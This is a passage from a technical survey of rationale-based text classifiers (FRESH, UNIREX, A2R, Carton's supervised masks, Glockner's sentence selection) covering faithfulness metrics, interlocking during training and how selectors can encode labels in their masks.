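The soft-attention classifiers trained on labels alone, so the benchmark can't show whether supervised attention would match a supervised selector on any measure. Comparing a token F1 in one table with an AUPRC in the other would also be meaningless.

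On Evidence Inference, the attention weights were plausible but not faithful. Their AUPRC was 0.506, compared with 0.014 for random scores, but removing the words with the most attention did not reduce the classifier's confidence (comprehensiveness was −0.002). The classifier performed poorly, with a label score of 0.429, so little of its confidence may have been well founded before the words were removed.

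The full-text classifier has essentially the same architecture as the joint model's predictor, and on four datasets both used BERT. The full-text classifier's label scores were 0.970 on film reviews, 0.655 on MultiRC, 0.487 on CoS-E and 0.960 on e-SNLI. The joint model with highlights scored between 0 and 5.6 points lower. The small gaps on MultiRC and CoS-E mean little, since the predictor could do almost as well there without useful text.

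### FRESH: from any importance score to a hard mask

Joint training is difficult because the label loss has to pass through a mask of zeros and ones. Jain and colleagues avoided the problem with FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), which needs no human highlights and trains its parts separately:

1. A support model trains on full texts and labels. Its only purpose is to give each token an importance score, which can come from attention, gradients or any other attribution method.
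2. A simple rule, or a selector that learns to imitate it, turns the scores into a hard selection of fixed length.
3. A new predictor trains and makes its predictions on the selected text alone.

Suppose attention gives the words of "Wonderfully funny despite its length" scores of 0.28, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.32, and the rule keeps two words. Taking the two highest scores selects "Wonderfully" and "length". Taking the best continuous span selects "Wonderfully funny", whose total of 0.53 is the highest for any two neighbouring words.

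Attention weights can be useful for choosing a mask even if they poorly explain the support model that produced them. FRESH uses the weights only to select words, and the new predictor receives only those words. If the support model had really relied on "despite", FRESH would not reveal this, but the new predictor's label would still depend only on the selected words.

Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with Lei's model and a full-text classifier, all without human highlights. The table shows macro F1 under the better selection rule for each method and dataset. The AGNews task is to sort news stories by topic. This version of Evidence Inference uses only abstracts.

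| Model | SST | AGNews | Evidence Inference | Film reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept by the selector | 20% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Full text | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Lei's model | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| FRESH, attention | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| FRESH, gradients | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

FRESH came within 1 to 5 points of the full-text classifier on every dataset except SST, where keeping 20% of an average sentence leaves three or four words. It was also more stable than Lei's model, which ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 across five random seeds on SST, while FRESH with attention ranged from 0.80 to 0.82. However, the comparison somewhat favours FRESH because its predictor trained on texts of the fixed length, while Jain and colleagues cut the selections of Lei's model to that length only at test time.

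They then added human highlights for 20%, 50% or all of the training texts on two datasets. On Evidence Inference, highlights improved label scores slightly for FRESH and considerably for Lei's model. On MultiRC, they helped neither model. In ERASER, highlights had made no difference to Lei's model on Evidence Inference. ERASER used full articles, which average 4,761 tokens, while these experiments used abstracts, which average 349 words, so a selector may have had a much better chance of learning from the highlights here.

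In a separate study, people tried to classify 100 film reviews from the selected text alone. They classified 99 correctly from human highlights, 92 from continuous spans selected by FRESH and 84 from random continuous spans. The high score for random spans suggests that film reviews are very repetitive. On MultiRC the figures were 87, 69 and 65, so FRESH's selections there helped human readers only a little more than random ones.

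FRESH also seems to work on new kinds of text. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained FRESH and another select-then-predict model without human highlights on one set of reviews and tested them on other sets. Both performed comparably to full-text classifiers.

### UNIREX: the same highlights with and without a mask

Chan and colleagues added a highlight loss to FRESH and to A2R, a select-then-predict model trained alongside a second predictor that has access to the full text. They compared these models with several full-text classifiers that also used highlights, none of which supervised attention. The experiment therefore compares masks with other ways of adding human-like explanations to a full-text classifier.

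UNIREX's own designs use an extractor, which learns to score tokens like the annotators, and a classifier that receives the whole text. The full training loss is

L = L_class + α_c L_comp + α_s L_suff + α_p L_highlights

L_highlights trains the extractor. L_comp and L_suff train the classifier to do well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the extractor's top-ranked tokens r. With CE for the classifier's cross-entropy on the correct label,

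L_comp = max(−m, CE(x) − CE(x∖r)) + m

Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 on the full text and 0.40 without the top tokens. The cross-entropies are 0.11 and 0.92. With a margin m of 1, the loss is about 0.19, and it reaches zero once the probability without those tokens falls to about 0.33. L_suff has the same form but is lower when the probability on the top tokens alone is high.

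Ranking tokens and discarding those below a cutoff blocks the gradient from the classifier to the extractor. When the two have separate encoders, the extractor therefore learns only from the highlights, and the classifier has to adapt to the tokens the extractor selects.

The table gives accuracy for SST and CoS-E and macro F1 for the rest, in per cent. All the models were trained on highlights. SGT is a full-text classifier trained to make the words that Integrated Gradients scores highest sufficient for its prediction. The paper prints 77.31 for A2R on e-SNLI, apparently copied from the token F1 column, so the table uses the value implied by the paper's normalised scores.

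| Model | Predictor receives | SST | Film reviews | CoS-E | MultiRC | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRESH | selected text | 78.95 | 74.84 | 20.36 | 38.41 | 73.44 |
| A2R | selected text | 81.26 | 73.22 | 20.91 | 41.42 | 77.70 |
| SGT | full text | 93.70 | 95.66 | 64.57 | 69.91 | 90.36 |
| UNIREX, highlight loss only | full text | 94.86 | 95.83 | 64.13 | 69.91 | 90.80 |
| UNIREX, all losses, separate encoders | full text | 93.81 | 94.33 | 62.50 | 67.53 | 90.51 |
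| UNIREX, all losses, shared encoder | full text | 93.68 | 94.83 | 62.09 | 69.20 | 90.59 |

FRESH and UNIREX with the highlight loss only have identical agreement scores on all five datasets, so they probably use the same trained selector. FRESH's predictor receives only the selected tokens, whereas the selector in this version of UNIREX plays no part in the prediction. The system is an ordinary classifier beside a separate program that imitates annotators. UNIREX scored 16 to 44 points higher than FRESH at predicting labels.

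Chan and colleagues argue that select-then-predict models lose accuracy because they hide text from the predictor and are hard to train end to end. FRESH isn't trained end to end, and hidden text is unlikely to explain its low score on film reviews. Its selections on that dataset had a token F1 of 0.895, and Jain's human readers classified 99 of 100 reviews from human highlights. With these selections, FRESH scored 74.84 with a standard deviation of 12.22, compared with 94.00 when Integrated Gradients chose the words. The predictor probably failed to learn reliably from evidence that was in the selected text. The token F1 is surprisingly high, since annotators' average agreement with the majority was only 0.80 in ERASER.

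On CoS-E, FRESH trained on highlights did no better than picking one of the five answers at random, and it scored only 24.81 without them. The mask may also have removed the answer options, which annotators had no reason to highlight, leaving the predictor with the same input for every option. This would also explain the collapse on MultiRC, where FRESH scored 64.47 without highlights. ERASER's joint model, which always kept the question, scored 0.655 on MultiRC and 0.477 on CoS-E. These scores are up to 5.6 points below the full-text classifier's, a gap that better estimates how much a supervised mask lowers performance.

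The remaining scores for SST show what the extra accuracy gave up.

| Model | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRESH | 0.715 | 0.844 | 0.175 | 0 |
| A2R | 0.710 | 0.856 | 0.290 | 0 |
| SGT | 0.510 | 0.504 | 0.139 | 0.137 |
| UNIREX, highlight loss only | 0.715 | 0.844 | 0.142 | 0.255 |
| UNIREX, all losses, separate encoders | 0.728 | 0.858 | 0.319 | 0.167 |
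| UNIREX, all losses, shared encoder | 0.707 | 0.826 | 0.302 | 0.113 |

FRESH and A2R have sufficiency scores of zero by design, since their predictors receive only the selected text. UNIREX trained with only the highlight loss has a sufficiency of 0.255, meaning that its classifier's confidence fell by about 25 percentage points, on average, when it received only the highlighted words. Adding the faithfulness losses reduced this drop but did not remove it. SGT's highlights barely resemble the annotators' despite the highlight loss. Similarly, joint training on input-times-gradient barely changed that method's scores in Ferreira's experiments.

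Extractors also need few human annotations to produce plausible highlights. UNIREX's extractors still had an AUPRC of around 0.75 when trained with highlights for 0.5% of the SST training set, about 35 sentences. A developer could easily add convincing highlights to a classifier that did not use them.

The improvement in comprehensiveness should be interpreted cautiously, because UNIREX trains on nearly the same quantity that it reports. Chan and colleagues also trained the SST classifier to do well on these tests with fixed selections. Comprehensiveness was 0.232 when the selection was the human highlights and 0.242 when it was their inverse, which ranks the unhighlighted words first. Even random scores gave 0.171, compared with 0.119 for an ordinary classifier with Integrated Gradients. The classifier can evidently learn to depend on almost any words the extractor selects. This real change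 in behaviour partly carried over to Yelp reviews, where comprehensiveness was 0.265. But it is an average tendency, and an unhighlighted word may still determine the label in any single text.

### What each design guarantees before testing

A user of the joint model, the pipeline or FRESH knows without testing that the predictor computed the label from only the selected text and, where there is one, the question. This holds however complex the predictor is, provided that it encodes the selected text from scratch and shares no vectors with the selector. Human highlights only influence which words the selector keeps, and don't create or strengthen this guarantee.

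With SGT, UNIREX and ERASER's soft-attention classifiers, the predicted label can depend on any word in the text. UNIREX's faithfulness losses make some of this dependence less likely but don't rule any of it out.

Chan and colleagues point out that a hard mask ensures sufficiency but not comprehensiveness, because the discarded text may contain equally good evidence for the same label. The mask also doesn't show why the selector chose those words, and the choice may itself encode the label.

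It also does not ensure that the predictor uses the words sensibly. On the SST sentence "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description", A2R selected words much like those the annotators had marked, but it labelled the sentence positive. When five people tried to guess A2R's labels from its highlights on 50 sentences, they were right only 41% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with A2R's reported accuracy of 81%, so the study may have used an unusually poor version of the model.

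The guarantee is also more useful when the selection is short. A doctor can check one selected sentence from a trial report in seconds. FRESH keeps 30% of a film review, or about 220 words, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't narrow the selection further.

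## Designs that share features of both approaches

A select-then-predict model can guarantee which words the predictor used because it removes the others before encoding. Three systems change part of this design. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton and colleagues got their best accuracy from models that select words but leave the whole text visible. This improved accuracy by at most 0.2 points and lost the guarantee. In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) weight sentences softly during training but compute each prediction from one sentence. In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) present A2R, which uses soft attention to train a selector and then discards the attention-based predictor.

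### A supervised mask that rarely helped

Carton and colleagues started from Lei's select-then-predict model and trained it on human highlights from three ERASER datasets. They used one BERT model as the selector and another as the predictor. The mask never removes the question in MultiRC or the claim in FEVER. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the text below explains the tags in the last two rows.

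| Model | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full text | 68.1 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| Mask, labels only | 67.2 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| Mask, trained on highlights | 67.0 | 90.7 | 87.8 |
| Best modified model without tags | 71.0 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Best modified model with tags | 71.2 | 91.5 | 90.1 |

The supervised mask beat plain BERT only on FEVER, by half a point. On MultiRC, training on human highlights raised the selector's token F1 from 22.2 to 46.5 but did not make the predicted labels more accurate.

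Carton and colleagues raised plain BERT's accuracy on MultiRC from 68% to 74% by giving it only the words that people had highlighted. The selector's imperfect predictions of those highlights were much less useful.

### Missing words and extra words

To find out which errors in human highlights matter, Carton and colleagues either dropped random highlighted tokens or added random tokens from the rest of the passage before giving the highlights to BERT. On MultiRC, BERT performed better with the highlights than with the full passage until about 40% of the highlighted tokens were gone. Adding the same number of irrelevant tokens did much less harm.

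In one MultiRC example, the question is how many people Susan called. According to the passage, she called all her friends, and she has five. If the selection omits the number of friends, the predictor may be unable to answer, whereas an extra sentence about Susan being sad only adds irrelevant text.

This helps explain the mask's poor result on MultiRC. Its selector found only 52.9% of the highlighted tokens, less than the roughly 60% that BERT needed. That threshold is only a rough guide, because a trained selector doesn't miss words at random and its predictor can adapt to incomplete text. On FEVER, BERT needed more than 90% of the highlighted tokens, yet the supervised mask found 76.7% and did slightly better than BERT.

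On e-SNLI, the pattern reversed after BERT had also trained on highlighted text, and extra tokens did more harm than missing ones. This version of BERT was almost 100% accurate when it received only human highlights. Carton and colleagues attribute that to label leakage, because the annotators had followed different highlighting instructions for different labels. The choice of highlighted words could therefore reveal the label, and adding random tokens would obscure it.

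Some highlights were also unhelpful. On MultiRC, BERT answered 26% of the questions incorrectly when given only the human rationales, but it answered 27% of those questions correctly when given the full passage.

Attention supervision may also benefit from including more words. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* compared two targets for HateXplain: all words highlighted by at least one annotator, and only those highlighted by every annotator. The larger target mostly gave better classification. For Pythia and ModernBERT, it produced the largest relative gain of any task in the study, while the smaller target gave BERT its worst result.

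### Four changes to the model

The usual highlight loss treats a missed token and an extra token alike. Carton and colleagues tried four changes:

- **Class weights** multiply the loss on highlighted tokens by 3 or 5, so that missing one costs more than selecting an extra one.
- **Sentence-level selection** averages the selector's scores over each sentence, then keeps or drops the whole sentence.
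- **Selective supervision** ignores the highlights on a training example if the predictor gets the label wrong when it receives only those highlights.
- **Importance embeddings** tag each token as selected or unselected without removing any.

For a token with vector e_i and a selection value z_i between zero and one, the tagged vector is

e_i + z_i e_selected + (1 − z_i) e_unselected

The model learns two tag vectors, one for words the selector keeps and one for words it rejects, and adds the matching tag to each word's original vector. If the selector rejects "despite", the predictor can still use the word because its original vector stays in the sum. Tagged text differs so much from ordinary text that Carton and colleagues first had to train the predictor on text tagged with human highlights.

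They trained models with 72 combinations of settings on MultiRC and on FEVER, and 36 on e-SNLI, then used regression to estimate the average effect of each change on accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class weights | +1.7 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Sentence-level selection | +1.5 | +0.1 | not tested |
| Importance embeddings | +1.2 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| Selective supervision | +0.4 | −0.6 | −3.2 |

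The three smallest estimates (0.1, 0.4 and 0.5) are not statistically significant. Selective supervision was meant to favour useful highlights, but on FEVER it reduced the selector's F1 on those highlights from 79.0 to 61.2, possibly because it left less training data. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* later concluded that sufficiency poorly predicts which highlights will help in training.

The three most accurate models all used tags along with other changes. The MultiRC model added sentence-level selection and a class weight of 5, the FEVER model added sentence-level selection, and the e-SNLI model added a class weight of 3. Their gains over plain BERT were significant on MultiRC and FEVER but not on e-SNLI. Each was the best of dozens of versions, whereas the plain supervised mask was the best of only three, so comparing them with the mask favours the modified models.

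### What tags give up

Carton and colleagues concede that tags provide only a "weak guarantee" that the predictor uses the selected tokens. If training made the tag vectors for selected and unselected tokens identical, the selector's choices would have no effect on the label, but the system would still display them. Even when the tags affect the label, an unselected word can decide it.

When the tags marked human highlights instead of the selector's choices, the accuracy of the best MultiRC model rose from 71.2% to 74.5%. This shows that changing the tags changes some answers, but it does not show that the predictor ignores unselected words.

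A FEVER example shows that selecting the right evidence may not be enough for a correct classification. The claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros., but the text names the Wanda Group as its parent company. The annotators had not highlighted that passage. The best model selected it but still classified the claim as supported.

On MultiRC, the best model with tags was only 0.2 points more accurate than the best model without them, a difference of about ten of the 4,848 test examples. The masked model had a recall of 82.5% and a precision of 39.7%, which implies that it kept about a third of each passage. If its mask values are rounded to zero or one in use, it offers the guarantee and almost all of the extra accuracy. Tags helped more on average (1.2 points), perhaps because they let a predictor recover from a poor selector.

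The e-SNLI comparison is less useful because the best masked model's selector must have kept essentially every token. It had 100% recall, and its 20.2% precision was close to the 21% of tokens that people highlight in that dataset, according to *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*. The model's 89.9% accuracy is therefore effectively that of a full-text classifier.

### One sentence for each prediction

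Glockner and colleagues keep soft weights but apply them to losses instead of word vectors. Their model splits a document into sentences and passes each one through BERT separately, together with the question or claim. It also makes a prediction from the question or claim alone. Each prediction consists of a score for every label, and the highest score serves as the model's confidence c_i. A softmax turns the confidences into weights, and training minimises the weighted sum of the individual losses:

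w_i = exp(c_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(c_j/τ)

L = Σ_i w_i L_i

One FEVER claim is that Joan Crawford has had four marriages. Suppose the scores for *supports* and *refutes* are 3 and 0 with the sentence "Crawford married four times", 0.5 and 0.3 with a sentence about her children, and 1 and 0 with the claim alone. At τ = 1, the weights are 0.82, 0.07 and 0.11. The correct label is *supports*, so the losses are 0.05, 0.60 and 0.31, and their weighted sum is about 0.12, compared with 0.32 under equal weights. The model can therefore reduce its loss by becoming more confident about sentences that lead to the right label and less confident about the others.

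At prediction time, the model takes its label from the single most confident sentence-level prediction and displays the corresponding sentence. Another sentence could change the label only by producing a more confident prediction. This guarantees that the label came from the displayed sentence, but it doesn't show which words in that sentence mattered. RA-CNN also encodes sentences separately, but it adds their vectors together before classifying.

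Highlights are optional. When they are used, an additional loss raises the confidence of highlighted sentences and lowers that of the rest. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs. Sentence F1 compares the chosen sentence with the most similar human rationale.

| Dataset | BERT, full text: accuracy | Labels only: accuracy | Sentence F1 | With highlights: accuracy | Sentence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
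| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.1 | 79.7 | 90.7 | 91.9 |
| MultiRC | 67.7 | 66.8 | 21.4 | 69.1 | 46.1 |
| Film reviews | 90.1 | 60.6 | 40.4 | 85.8 | 72.6 |

On FEVER and MultiRC, restricting each prediction to one sentence barely reduced performance, even without training on highlights. Highlights improved the choice of sentence far more than they improved accuracy. They also raised average F1 from 65.1 to 67.8 on a special FEVER test in which wording cues in the claim don't reveal the answer.

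The small drop in performance on MultiRC is suspicious because every human rationale in that dataset contains at least two sentences. Glockner and colleagues found that many questions have shortcuts. Full-text BERT had an F1 of 93.3 on the examples that all three of their single-sentence models answered correctly, and 11.8 on those that none did. The sentences selected for positive answers tended to share words with the proposed answer. Restricting the model to one sentence may therefore have lowered performance so little because full-text BERT wasn't combining sentences either.

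The main weakness of the design is clear in film reviews. One negative review praises the actors for several sentences before concluding that "the film ultimately fails". A model trained on labels alone learns either to classify this praise as negative or to be less confident about it, and both make positive reviews harder to recognise. The model identified 93% of negative reviews in the development data but only 32% of positive ones. Highlights raised test accuracy by 25 points because they direct the model to the sentences that express the overall verdict.

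Because the model processes each sentence separately, it also can't work out whom "she" refers to if the name is in an earlier sentence. Glockner and colleagues recommend showing readers the chosen sentence in its original context, although readers then see information that the model did not use.

### Highlights can add sentences the model does not need

Glockner and colleagues regard selections learned without highlights as more trustworthy, because the model learns to select sentences only by how much they help with the task. They found some evidence for this in a version that could select two sentences. On MultiRC, it selected just one sentence in 99.0% of cases when trained without highlights, but two in 51.4% of cases when trained with them.

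The comparison covered cases in which both versions gave the same answer and the supervised version selected the other version's sentence plus one more. When the answer was *true*, the supervised model gave the same answer from the shared sentence alone 96.8% of the time, but from the added sentence alone only 51.3% of the time. Many added sentences apparently served to match the highlights and were not needed for the answer. But when the answer was *false*, the added sentence alone gave the same answer 99.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% for the shared sentence.

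A supervised selection can therefore guarantee that nothing else was used and still contain material that made no difference.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes a more flexible design of the same kind. The model learns several groups of input features, each containing the top 20% by attention score, and makes a separate prediction from each group. It then weights the groups with sparsemax, a function similar to softmax that can set weights to exactly zero. Combining several predictions might suit a film review with both praise and criticism, though the user would have to consider every group with a positive weight.

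### How a selector and predictor trap each other

A2R addresses what Yu and colleagues call interlocking, a problem in training select-then-predict models. The predictor learns only from text that the selector chooses, so it learns to use that text well, even if better evidence was available. Training then doesn't push the selector to choose different text.

Suppose a document has two sentences, and the first is better evidence. The numbers below are losses from an example by Yu and colleagues.

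| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The lowest possible loss is 1, when the selector picks sentence 1 and the predictor is fitted to it. But if the selector starts with sentence 2 and the predictor adapts to it, the loss is 2, and neither module can lower it by changing alone. Switching the selector to sentence 1 would raise the loss to 10 because the predictor has not learned to use that sentence. Refitting the predictor to sentence 1 while the selector still picks sentence 2 would raise it to 20.

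Gradual change doesn't solve the problem either. Let π be the probability of picking sentence 1. The expected loss is 20 − 19π with a predictor fitted to sentence 1, and 2 + 8π with one fitted to sentence 2. Even if we always use the better of the two predictors, the loss rises from 2 at π = 0 to about 7.3 at π = 2/3, then falls to 1 at π = 1. A selector that starts with π near zero and follows the gradient will move back toward sentence 2.

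Yu and colleagues prove that this shape is general. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is linear in the selection probabilities. Choosing the best predictor for each setting of those probabilities gives the minimum of many linear functions, which is always concave. A concave function can have a local minimum at each extreme, where the selector always makes the same choice.

Human highlights offer one way out of this trap because the highlight loss reaches the selector without passing through the predictor. In the example, a highlight term that added more than 8 to the loss for sentence 2 would make the selector switch even if the predictor were badly fitted. Supervised pipelines avoid the trap by training the two modules separately. Carton and colleagues instead trained their predictor on full texts before joint training, which seemed to make the selector less likely to keep everything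 or nothing.

The same trap may explain an odd result from Glockner and colleagues. Without highlights, one of their three MultiRC runs never chose a highlighted sentence, while about half of the choices in the other two were correct. They attribute the failed run to an unlucky start that made the model settle on arbitrary features too quickly. As in Yu's argument, their loss is a weighted average of separate losses, but the proof doesn't apply directly because one network both selects and predicts. Runs trained with highlights were much more consistent.

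### Soft attention as a temporary aid

Soft attention mixes the sentences before the predictor processes them, so the predictor learns something about both. Yu and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions the resulting loss is convex, so it has no local minimum worse than the global one. But the loss is usually lowest when both sentences get weight, because two sentences contain more information than one. The weaker sentence may even get the larger weight.

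The appendix to *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* considers a predictor powerful enough to extract all the available information. The loss is convex in this case too, but by the same argument it would be equal for every set of positive weights, because the predictor could undo any rescaling of the words. The weights would not indicate which sentence matters, so although convexity makes attention easier to train, it does not make it more faithful.

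A2R therefore trains a selector with two predictors. The selector produces one set of attention weights. The soft predictor receives the whole text with these weights, while the hard predictor receives only the tokens or sentences with the highest weights. The modules minimise two losses:

selector and soft predictor: L_soft + λ L_gap

hard predictor: L_hard + λ L_gap

L_soft and L_hard penalise wrong labels. L_gap is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictors' label probabilities, which is zero when they agree. The selector gets no gradient from L_hard, so it learns from the more stable soft predictor. L_gap penalises weights that work only when the whole text is available.

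After training, A2R uses only the hard predictor. The two predictors share encoder parameters, but the hard predictor encodes the masked text from scratch, so unselected text still cannot reach it. A2R uses the full text to help training but not to make the final prediction, which is the reverse of Carton's tags.

### How well A2R escapes the trap

Yu and colleagues trained A2R without highlights and used them only to evaluate its selections. They tested it on beer reviews, where the first sentence usually describes the beer's appearance and is almost never the right evidence for its aroma or palate. To give the system a bad start, they trained the hard predictor on first sentences alone for up to 20 epochs before training the whole system. In a separate experiment, they added a comma or full stop to the start of each review, with the choice of mark matching the label up to 80% of the time.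 The table shows the hardest version of each test, in per cent.

| Test | Lei's model: token F1 | First sentence chosen | A2R: token F1 | First sentence chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, bad start | 11.0 | 80.5 | 46.3 | 41.5 |
| Palate, bad start | 0.6 | 100.0 | 0.6 | 97.0 |
| Aroma, punctuation cue | 3.4 | 99.9 | 53.2 | 29.8 |
| Palate, punctuation cue | 0.6 | 100.0 | 43.5 | 29.6 |

A2R escaped this problem in three of the four tests, though it still chose the first sentence far too often. Accuracy barely reflected the difference between the models. With the punctuation cue, Lei's model classified aroma with 83.3% accuracy and A2R with 85.8%.

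Yu and colleagues repeated the failed palate test with λ = 0, which leaves the selector to learn from soft attention alone, and it still chose the first sentence 97.3% of the time. They suspect that the overtrained predictor's gradients had become too small. Their proof assumes that the predictor is refitted perfectly for every set of attention weights, which real training doesn't do, so a convex loss doesn't guarantee that the selector will escape.

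With ordinary initialization, A2R's token F1, which measures agreement with human highlights, was 70.0 for aroma and 58.0 for palate on the beer reviews, against 65.9 and 51.0 for Lei's model. The two models were level on appearance, where Yu and colleagues saw no sign of interlocking. On film reviews, A2R scored 34.9 and Lei's model 24.1. A2R improved accuracy on the beer reviews by less than one point.

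*Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) argues that a third module makes the system larger and training more complicated. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, argue that soft guidance reduces interlocking without eliminating it. A hard mask may stay the same over many small updates to the selector, while the predictor overfits to it. They instead use a genetic algorithm that creates many selectors, trains a new predictor for each, and combines and alters the best selectors to produce the next generation.

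They did not test A2R, but they did test G-RAT, a later model that also uses soft attention as a guide. On HateXplain, they first trained the selectors to use the first token as a signal for the label. Compared with a normal start, this lowered G-RAT's token F1 from 36.2 to 34.3, while the token F1 of a model without soft guidance fell from 31.2 to 7.2. Soft guidance therefore worked better here than their criticism suggests. On artificial strings of letters, however, G-RAT's results varied widely between runs.

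The genetic method scored 42.8 on HateXplain after the bad start, and its classification F1 was lower than G-RAT's (69.9 against 73.2). In the ordinary comparison, it took about 78 minutes per run instead of four, on texts of at most 30 tokens.

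## What a supervised hard mask does not block

Write a select-then-predict model as

label = f(x_S), with S = s(x)

where s is the selector, f is the predictor and x_S is the text that the selector keeps from the full text x. With a hard mask applied before encoding, any two texts with the same x_S get the same label. The mask guarantees nothing more. Changing an unselected word can still change which tokens the selector keeps, and a different selection can produce a different label.

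### A comma for positive, a full stop for negative

Suppose a selector may keep only one token from each film review. During joint training, it learns to recognise positive reviews from words such as "Wonderfully funny", but it keeps a comma when a review is positive and a full stop when it is negative. The predictor learns to classify a review as positive if it receives a comma and negative if it receives a full stop.

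| Review | Token kept | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| "Wonderfully funny, despite its length." | , | positive |
| "Dull, despite its famous cast." | . | negative |

Both reviews contain both punctuation marks, so neither mark is evidence about the film. The selector encodes the label in its choice of which mark to display. The predictor uses only the displayed token, and the model gets a perfect sufficiency score because the comma alone produces the same prediction as the whole review.

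*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2021) calls this a Trojan explanation. It points out that researchers usually accept a highlight as faithful if the highlighted text was provably the predictor's only input, and the comma meets that condition. The label could also depend on the position of the selected words, how many there are, or how many capital letters they contain. A selector could also signal one class by leaving out all the evidence for the others. Longer selections leave more room for such codes. There are 53,130 ways to choose five words from 25, and a code for two labels only has to divide these selections into two groups.

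Jointly trained models can learn codes like this in practice. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) reports that L2X, a jointly trained selector and predictor, classified digits with 96% accuracy from a single selected feature. The predictor had adapted to the selector and could infer the digit from the mask. *Hide&Seek* (2026) describes an earlier proof that a selector can encode the label whenever the input has at least as many features as labels, by reserving one feature for each label. It extends the argument to a more general setting with no limit on the number of labels.

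### What the mask alone reveals

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for such signals in text classifiers by training a separate network to predict a model's labels from its mask alone, without the words. The models they tested included FRESH, whose selector and predictor are trained separately. The scores are percentages.

| Dataset | Random guessing | From FRESH's mask |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 52.2 |
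| IMDB | 50.0 | 54.2 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 58.4 |
| AGNews | 25.0 | 35.4 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 38.9 |
| 20News (newsgroup posts) | 5.0 | 11.1 |

On SST-2, the mask of Lei's jointly trained model revealed more than FRESH's, with a score of 59.7.

Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that these results don't prove that the predictors use the signal. A mask can also reveal something about the label merely because of how the texts are written. It has one entry per token, so it shows how long the text is, and some news topics may have longer stories than others. Reviewers may tend to put praise and criticism in different places.

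In a second test on four datasets, counts of punctuation marks, capital letters and tokens in the selected text predicted FRESH's labels 1.2 to 3.6 points better than the same counts from the full text. The selections therefore carried slightly more of this kind of information than the texts they came from.

### A plausible word chosen for a hidden reason

A user would probably notice that a comma is a strange explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a failure that is much harder to spot, the dominant selector. They imagine a selector trained on human rationales and the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." In the training data, "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews, but annotators avoid highlighting it. The selector infers from "Iran" that the review is probably negative, then passes "disappointed" to the predictor.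 Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the predicted label, although the predictor never receives either word.

The predictor follows the selector because the selector has changed how strongly "disappointed" predicts a negative label. Suppose the word appears in 100 training reviews, 60 negative and 40 positive, and many of the positive ones contain "not disappointed". The word alone is weak evidence of a negative review. But if the selector keeps it in 57 of the negative reviews and only three of the positive ones, 95% of the reviews in which the predictor receives the word are negative, so the predictor learns to treat it as almost conclusive evidence.

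*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mechanism as a sampling bias. They argue that joint training can create a correlation between the selected text and a label even when the two are unrelated in the original data, so a clean dataset doesn't prevent the problem.

Training on human highlights may even encourage a selector to predict the label first. Annotators usually know the label when they highlight. In a mixed review, they mark the praise if the label is positive and the criticism if it is negative, so a selector can reproduce their highlights well only if it first predicts the label. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the result as a hidden "predict-select-predict" process.

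The guarantee about the predictor's input still holds. A user can correctly say that the predictor did not receive "Iran", but can't conclude that "Iran" had no effect on the label. Jacovi and Goldberg's example is hypothetical, and they did not measure how often trained selectors behave this way.

The proposed predict-select-verify design puts prediction before selection. A predictor labels the full text, a selector finds words that lead the same predictor to the same label, and the system checks that they do. The predictor also trains on randomly highlighted texts so that it can handle fragments. The selector can no longer cause the label, but the predictor is no longer limited to the selected words. In the review about Iran, the predictor could base a negative label on "Iran" and the system could still display "disappointed", provided that this word alone also produced a negative label.

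### Checking a claim without selecting it

*Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested for codes more directly. The task was FEVER, where a model checks a claim against a document. The selector and predictor were both BERT models, trained jointly on labels, without human highlights. The selector kept 10% or 20% of the tokens.

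Holvoet reasoned that nobody can check a claim without knowing what it is. She therefore added a penalty for every selected token that belonged to the claim:

L_claim = Σ z_i, summed over the tokens of the claim

Among the models trained with this penalty, those with the best validation accuracy selected none of the claim. They still classified 80% of test examples correctly with 10% of the text and 78% with 20%. BERT reached only 56% accuracy when trained on complete documents without the claims.

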